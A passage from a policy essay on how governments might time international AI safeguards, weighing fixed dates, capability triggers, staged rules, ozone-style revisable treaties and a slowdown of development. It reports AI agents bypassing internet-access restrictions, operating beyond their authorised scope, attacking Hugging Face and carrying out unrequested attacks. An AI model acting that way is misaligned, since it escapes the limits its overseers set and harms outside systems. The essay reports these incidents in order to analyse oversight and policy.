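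Money and training would help, but slowly. WAM reports that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. Orembo thinks it is unrealistic for each of Africa's 54 countries to build its own advanced testing institute and proposes that they share one under the African Union. Negotiating, funding and staffing a shared institute would almost certainly take more than a year, though a few existing centres could start testing models in local languages before then.

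More time would not necessarily make the text fairer, because poorer countries have fewer diplomats to send to a long series of meetings, and a slow negotiation may favour the states that can attend all of them. A better remedy is to include deployment harms, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits or a dangerous mistranslation, in the first version of the incident form. Adding boxes for these would take little work, and the reports would give poorer countries their own evidence for later talks.

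### The calendar to November 2027

| Date | Event | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet; Guterres leaves office | Explain what the joint guardrails are; the next Secretary-General decides whether to keep the date |
| 10 January 2027 | US–China trade truce runs out unless extended | Keep the AI talks separate from any new trade dispute |
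| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York | Discuss a full draft of common terms and an incident form |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | Announce joint tests and conditions for market access |
| September 2027 | New session of the UN General Assembly | Begin the formal adoption of a framework |
| 23 November 2027 | One year after the Bridgetown appeal | Publish an agreed text |
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's postponed high-risk duties begin | Compare Europe's first results with the UN text |

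The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the dates of the Miami meeting and the end of the trade truce. LaForge and Orr see the Geneva summit as the place for middle powers to present a common agenda, including red lines for frontier AI.

The General Assembly is the most realistic place to adopt a voluntary framework, because it can decide by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote, after the United States led several months of talks. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's 2026 high-level week, up from three in 2017. But those speeches do not commit any country to a text, and American support for another resolution is far less certain than in 2024.

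To have a text by November, governments would need a complete draft in New York in May, which means choosing the drafters by about February, a month after the new Secretary-General takes office. Common terms, an incident form, minimum rules for independent evaluators, and a trial of shared hacking tests among the institutes that already work together could fit that schedule. The framework could also ask developers to declare training runs above an agreed amount of computing power, as long as nobody treats the declaration as proof of safety. Agreed danger levels for AI capabilities, verified limits on training and a new overseer with its own staff would need later dates.

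## Alternatives to a fixed date

Agreed danger levels, verified limits and a new overseer would all take more than a year to prepare, and the evidence on AI progress does not show which later date would suit them. Governments could tie these safeguards to what models can do, introduce them on several dates, or agree on general rules and tighten them as they learn more. They could also try to slow AI development, which would leave more time to prepare every safeguard.

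### Capability triggers

A capability trigger needs a defined ability, a test for it, someone who decides whether a model has reached it, and a duty that then begins. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) suggests a mild version, in which UN members would explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the signatories named no thresholds and left those for governments to negotiate. Of the four parts, they have so far proposed only the duty to convene states.

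A trigger is attractive because nobody has to forecast when danger will arrive. The duties begin in 2027 if danger comes then, and companies avoid years of unnecessary rules if it doesn't come until 2040.

However, a trigger helps only if it goes off early enough for the safeguard to start working. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon *H*, horizons double every *D* months, and the safeguard has a lead time of *L* months. The trigger then has to be no higher than

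*H* × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

If the danger level is again set at a working month of 167 hours, purely for illustration, and the doubling time is four months, a safeguard with a lead time of eighteen months needs a trigger at about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026. With a lead time of six months, the trigger can be at 59 hours, but METR cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Governments therefore have to build most of the safeguard in advance and may still want a date for that work.

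International agreements have used triggers before. Members of the International Energy Agency agreed to share oil if supplies fell short by 7%. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, the shortage across the group stayed below that level, so general sharing did not begin. Oil prices still more than doubled. The founders had based the trigger on supply, which they could measure, but much of the harm came through the price. An AI trigger based on one kind of test could miss a danger that the test does not measure.

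OpenAI provides the best recent example of a trigger for AI. Its rules class a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not finished testing the model. Acting on suspicion partly makes up for slow tests, but it also adds computing overhead, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20% for the company's new monitoring.

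On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The New Indian Express article *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* describes a launch with restricted access and new guardrails. The trigger worked in that the company declared the result and strengthened its safeguards, but reaching the highest danger level did not stop the release.

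OpenAI had also changed what the level meant. Under the 2023 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. OpenAI judged its own compliance under both versions, but the later wording gives it more discretion. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another line in the 2025 version, which says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It described these changes as a tightening.

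Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable argument for the change, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and influence while its rivals continue. But Anthropic dropped the pledge before ever having to pause under it.

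These changes are strong evidence against relying on a trigger that can be rewritten by the party it binds. They are weaker evidence against an international trigger, because an agreement that also bound competitors would remove the main reason for abandoning the pledge. Governments could still weaken the threshold later, particularly to protect their own companies. One protection is to let independent evaluators decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and to require a large majority of states to overrule them.

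Tests that lag behind models' abilities are harder to fix. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions of AI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. Test results also depend on the tools a model has. OpenAI says Astra meets the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", so a model that falls short of a threshold in one test could meet it after someone gives it better software. Regulators would have to test models before release and again whenever the models' tools improved.

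*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty whose duties begin above a set amount of computing power. Regulators would not have to wait for test results, but computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI system can do.

### Staged dates

Governments can also set several dates instead of one. Simple duties start early, and harder ones start once people have had time to prepare.

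The EU's AI Act phases in its rules. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Lawmakers kept both dates but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which depended on unfinished technical standards. The earlier rules were already in place when the later ones were postponed. With one date for everything, the missing standards could have delayed the whole Act.

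Governments may adopt the easy stage and never reach the hard one. UN talks on cyber security are a discouraging example. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that a group of government experts first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The experts deadlocked in 2017, and the General Assembly started two rival sets of talks the next year. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. The permanent UN mechanism that followed is also non-binding, 22 years after the first meeting.

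Governments reduce this risk if they adopt the whole schedule at the start, so that anyone who wants to postpone a later stage has to win a new decision. This doesn't guarantee that later stages stay on schedule, as the high-risk duties showed, but it forces anyone seeking a delay to ask for it publicly. The cyber talks, by contrast, had no later stage to postpone.

An early stage can also be useful by itself. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that comprehensive rules may take years and that emergency mechanisms may be the least the US and China can agree on in the meantime. If an AI agent attacked a foreign power grid, a hotline could stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war, though it would not prevent the attack. This benefit does not depend on any later treaty.

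### The ozone agreements

Revisable agreements start with general commitments and leave the strict rules for later protocols that members can tighten. The most successful example deals with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that industry once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. International talks began in January 1982 and soon stalled. The United States, Canada and several northern European countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as some of them already had at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little at first because its factories had spare capacity.

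In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention without settling the dispute. They promised to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but the convention contained no limits on CFCs. At the same conference, they called for more talks on a CFC protocol and set a target date for it, asking for a conference to adopt the protocol in 1987 if possible.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal negotiations on a protocol resumed in December 1986. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. Important evidence from research flights came out two weeks after the signing.

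The Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest. Industrialised members had to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Developing countries that used little of them had ten more years. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Unlike the nuclear test-ban treaty, it did not require any particular country to ratify it. It took effect in January 1989.

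The Montreal Protocol's founders expected to revise it. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it represented enough of the world's consumption of them. The change bound every member without a new ratification. Adding new chemicals required an ordinary amendment, which states could decline to ratify.

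Members soon used these powers. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of the original CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries comply. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

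The same method has worked less well for climate change. Governments adopted a general climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for industrialised countries, in 1997. The protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs, and far more industries depended on them.

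AI usefully resembles CFCs in that a few companies make the most advanced products, but in other ways it is closer to fossil fuels. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a laboratory that gives up its most capable model has no equally valuable replacement to sell. Inspectors could also count tonnes of CFCs, but experts still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities.

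Speed is another difficulty. Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 180-fold in that time. An AI agreement would need reviews much more often than every four years, perhaps every six months, and a voting rule that lets a majority act on the results. Washington and Beijing would probably resist this rule more than any other part of the agreement, since it could bind them to limits they had voted against. Guterres's framework avoids this problem because it binds nobody, but that also means governments cannot use it to tighten the rules for a state that objects.

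### Faster legal forms

States can make international commitments without ratification. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology leaders require urgent international legal work. Lawyers have several instruments that are quicker than a full treaty, but each has a drawback.

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have long made other international agreements without that vote. The ALI Adviser traces these executive agreements to a postal convention of 1792 and cites one on prisoners of war from 1813. Executive agreements can bind the United States under international law, and a government that needs no parliamentary approval can conclude one in weeks.

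Governments increasingly choose non-binding agreements over binding ones. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, describe how non-binding agreements have come to overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in American practice. Their appeal for AI is obvious, but a president can often single-handedly reverse a predecessor's unilateral decisions. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, notes that the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight. In June 2026, the administration issued its own order setting up the first federal review framework for frontier models, which a later administration could also rescind.

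The UN Security Council can create binding duties for every member state at once, without ratification. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The Council could in principle order states to report AI agents that attack foreign computers. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, so the Council can act only as quickly as those two governments allow.

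Lawyers can also clarify existing law without waiting for states. The Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that includes former US State Department legal adviser Harold Koh, formed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Harvard Law School reports that the group issued several statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 specialists, because official efforts were "all stalemated". The group also plans to address AI. Such a statement could explain what a state owes its neighbours if an AI agent on its territory breaks into their hospitals' computer systems, but it could not create a duty to test models before release if existing law contains none.

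### Slowing development

In the earlier formula, safeguards are in time if *T* + *R* + *L* is no later than *C*, when dangerous capability arrives. Every option so far changes *T* + *R* + *L* or ties it to *C*. Slowing development instead makes *C* later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", so work on preventing harm could keep up. He has spoken of needing "an extra year or two". The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also supports slowing down to give safeguards more time. Common Dreams quotes passages in which Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

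Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that the three did not help work out the details, which matter a great deal.

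Delaying the dangerous capability by a year or two would require a large slowdown. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 13.5 months. To add a year, developers would have to slow progress by nearly half, stretching the doubling time to about 7.5 months. To add two years, they would have to slow it by almost two thirds. If only the leading company slows down, it can delay the capability by at most its lead over the next company, and by less if it stops sharing safety research that its rivals use.

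The pauses of 2026 were much smaller. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

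OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Epoch AI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

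These episodes show that companies can pause work in response to incidents despite competition. OpenAI stopped valuable work within days when its own systems misbehaved. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and had private reasons to repair its controls. None of the pauses required a rival to stop too. They therefore provide little evidence about whether those companies would accept a slower pace for two years.

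President Trump, the most powerful opponent of slowing down, vowed on the eve of the General Assembly not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argues that companies can judge each model separately. That is reasonable when a developer notices the danger in time, but OpenAI did not notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

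Rivalry between countries is a more serious objection. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* supports a pause but acknowledges the argument that it could not last because the United States and China both fear falling behind. In 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed a coalition led by those two countries. Members would cap the scale of training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips so that each side could check the other. If it worked, this would remove much of the reason to race. But it depends on verification technology that engineers are still developing, and on an agreement between the governments least willing to accept outside control.

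Waiting for that verification is also risky. An article in Persuasion argues for an international ban on superintelligence on the grounds that today's AI projects are large enough to find easily. As algorithms and chips improve, however, dangerous systems may need so few resources that nobody can monitor them. The same trend weakens any long pause, because a fixed cap on computing power would permit more capable models every year. A slowdown would gain less time than its length suggests unless the parties kept lowering the cap.

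Extra time also helps only if governments use it. Negotiators tend to hold back concessions until the end, and they may delay talks by two years if they hear that the danger is two years further away. A slowdown therefore strengthens the case for setting dates for work on safeguards.

### The options compared

| Option | Does it respond to surprise? | Can outsiders check it? | Who can evade it? | Does it create pressure now? |
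|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | No | Easily, if the text says what is due | Governments that adopt a weak text | Some, mostly on governments that already want a deal |
| Capability trigger | Yes, if tests find the ability in time | Only with access to the model | Developers that hide results; whoever can redefine the threshold | Little until a model comes close |
| Staged dates | Only if governments change the schedule | Easily, one stage at a time | Governments that postpone the hard stages | Yes for simple duties, less for hard ones |
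| Revisable agreement | Yes, as fast as its voting rule allows | It depends on the duties | States that stay out or reject later changes | Little unless it sets a date for the first strict rules |
| Slower development | It leaves more time to respond | Not reliably yet | Developers and countries that keep going | Yes on companies, but possibly less on governments |

A fixed date is the worst of these options at dealing with surprises, but it is among the easiest to check. Anyone can tell that November 2027 has passed without access to a laboratory, and a company cannot redefine the date. A capability trigger deals with surprises better but is harder to check, and it would leave governments free to do nothing until it is met. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. If that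 is right, a trigger written in advance would be more valuable than it looks today, because governments in a crisis could adopt rules that experts had already drafted and tested.

### A combined design

One agreement could use dates for preparation and a trigger for the restrictions. Suppose that governments did the following:

- By May 2027, they open talks at the UN dialogue in New York on binding limits for models with dangerous hacking abilities.
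- By November 2028, national institutes have a common hacking test in operation, and the participating states have agreed what happens when a model reaches the danger level.
- From then on, the limits begin whenever independent evaluators find that a model has reached that level or cannot rule it out. The developer isolates the model, keeps its weights private and delays its release until the evaluators approve the safeguards.

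The eighteen months between the two dates are slightly longer than the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns took to produce a treaty text among willing states. Governments would have to apply the agreement provisionally while their parliaments considered it, as the founders of the International Energy Agency did. As a backstop, they could also agree that if the test is not ready by November 2028, the limits will apply to every new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A country that delayed the test in the hope of avoiding limits would then face this cruder rule.

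If the trigger had applied to Astra, the limits would have begun in early August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company could not have released the model on 3 September without the evaluators' approval. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on 28 September, and approval that day would have meant a release 25 days late. That is a short delay, but evaluators might have asked for more work first because the institute found that Astra carried out unrequested attacks. The design would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack unless it also required tests before developers gave agents hacking tasks.

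The weakest point of a threshold is the decision that a model has crossed it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let an outsider stop one of its companies. The Indian Express reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI at the Security Council in September. If each government decides for its own companies, it has a reason to find that their models fall just short of the threshold.

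Tougher limits would strengthen that temptation. OpenAI declared its model Critical when the consequence was extra security and a restricted launch, and it might have interpreted the same results differently if the consequence had been a year's halt. Negotiators could make the first step mild, requiring only that the laboratory isolate the model and give evaluators access, and reserve a halt for models whose safeguards then fail. Other countries could refuse to buy models that had not gone through the process, but they could not stop a laboratory from using such a model internally.
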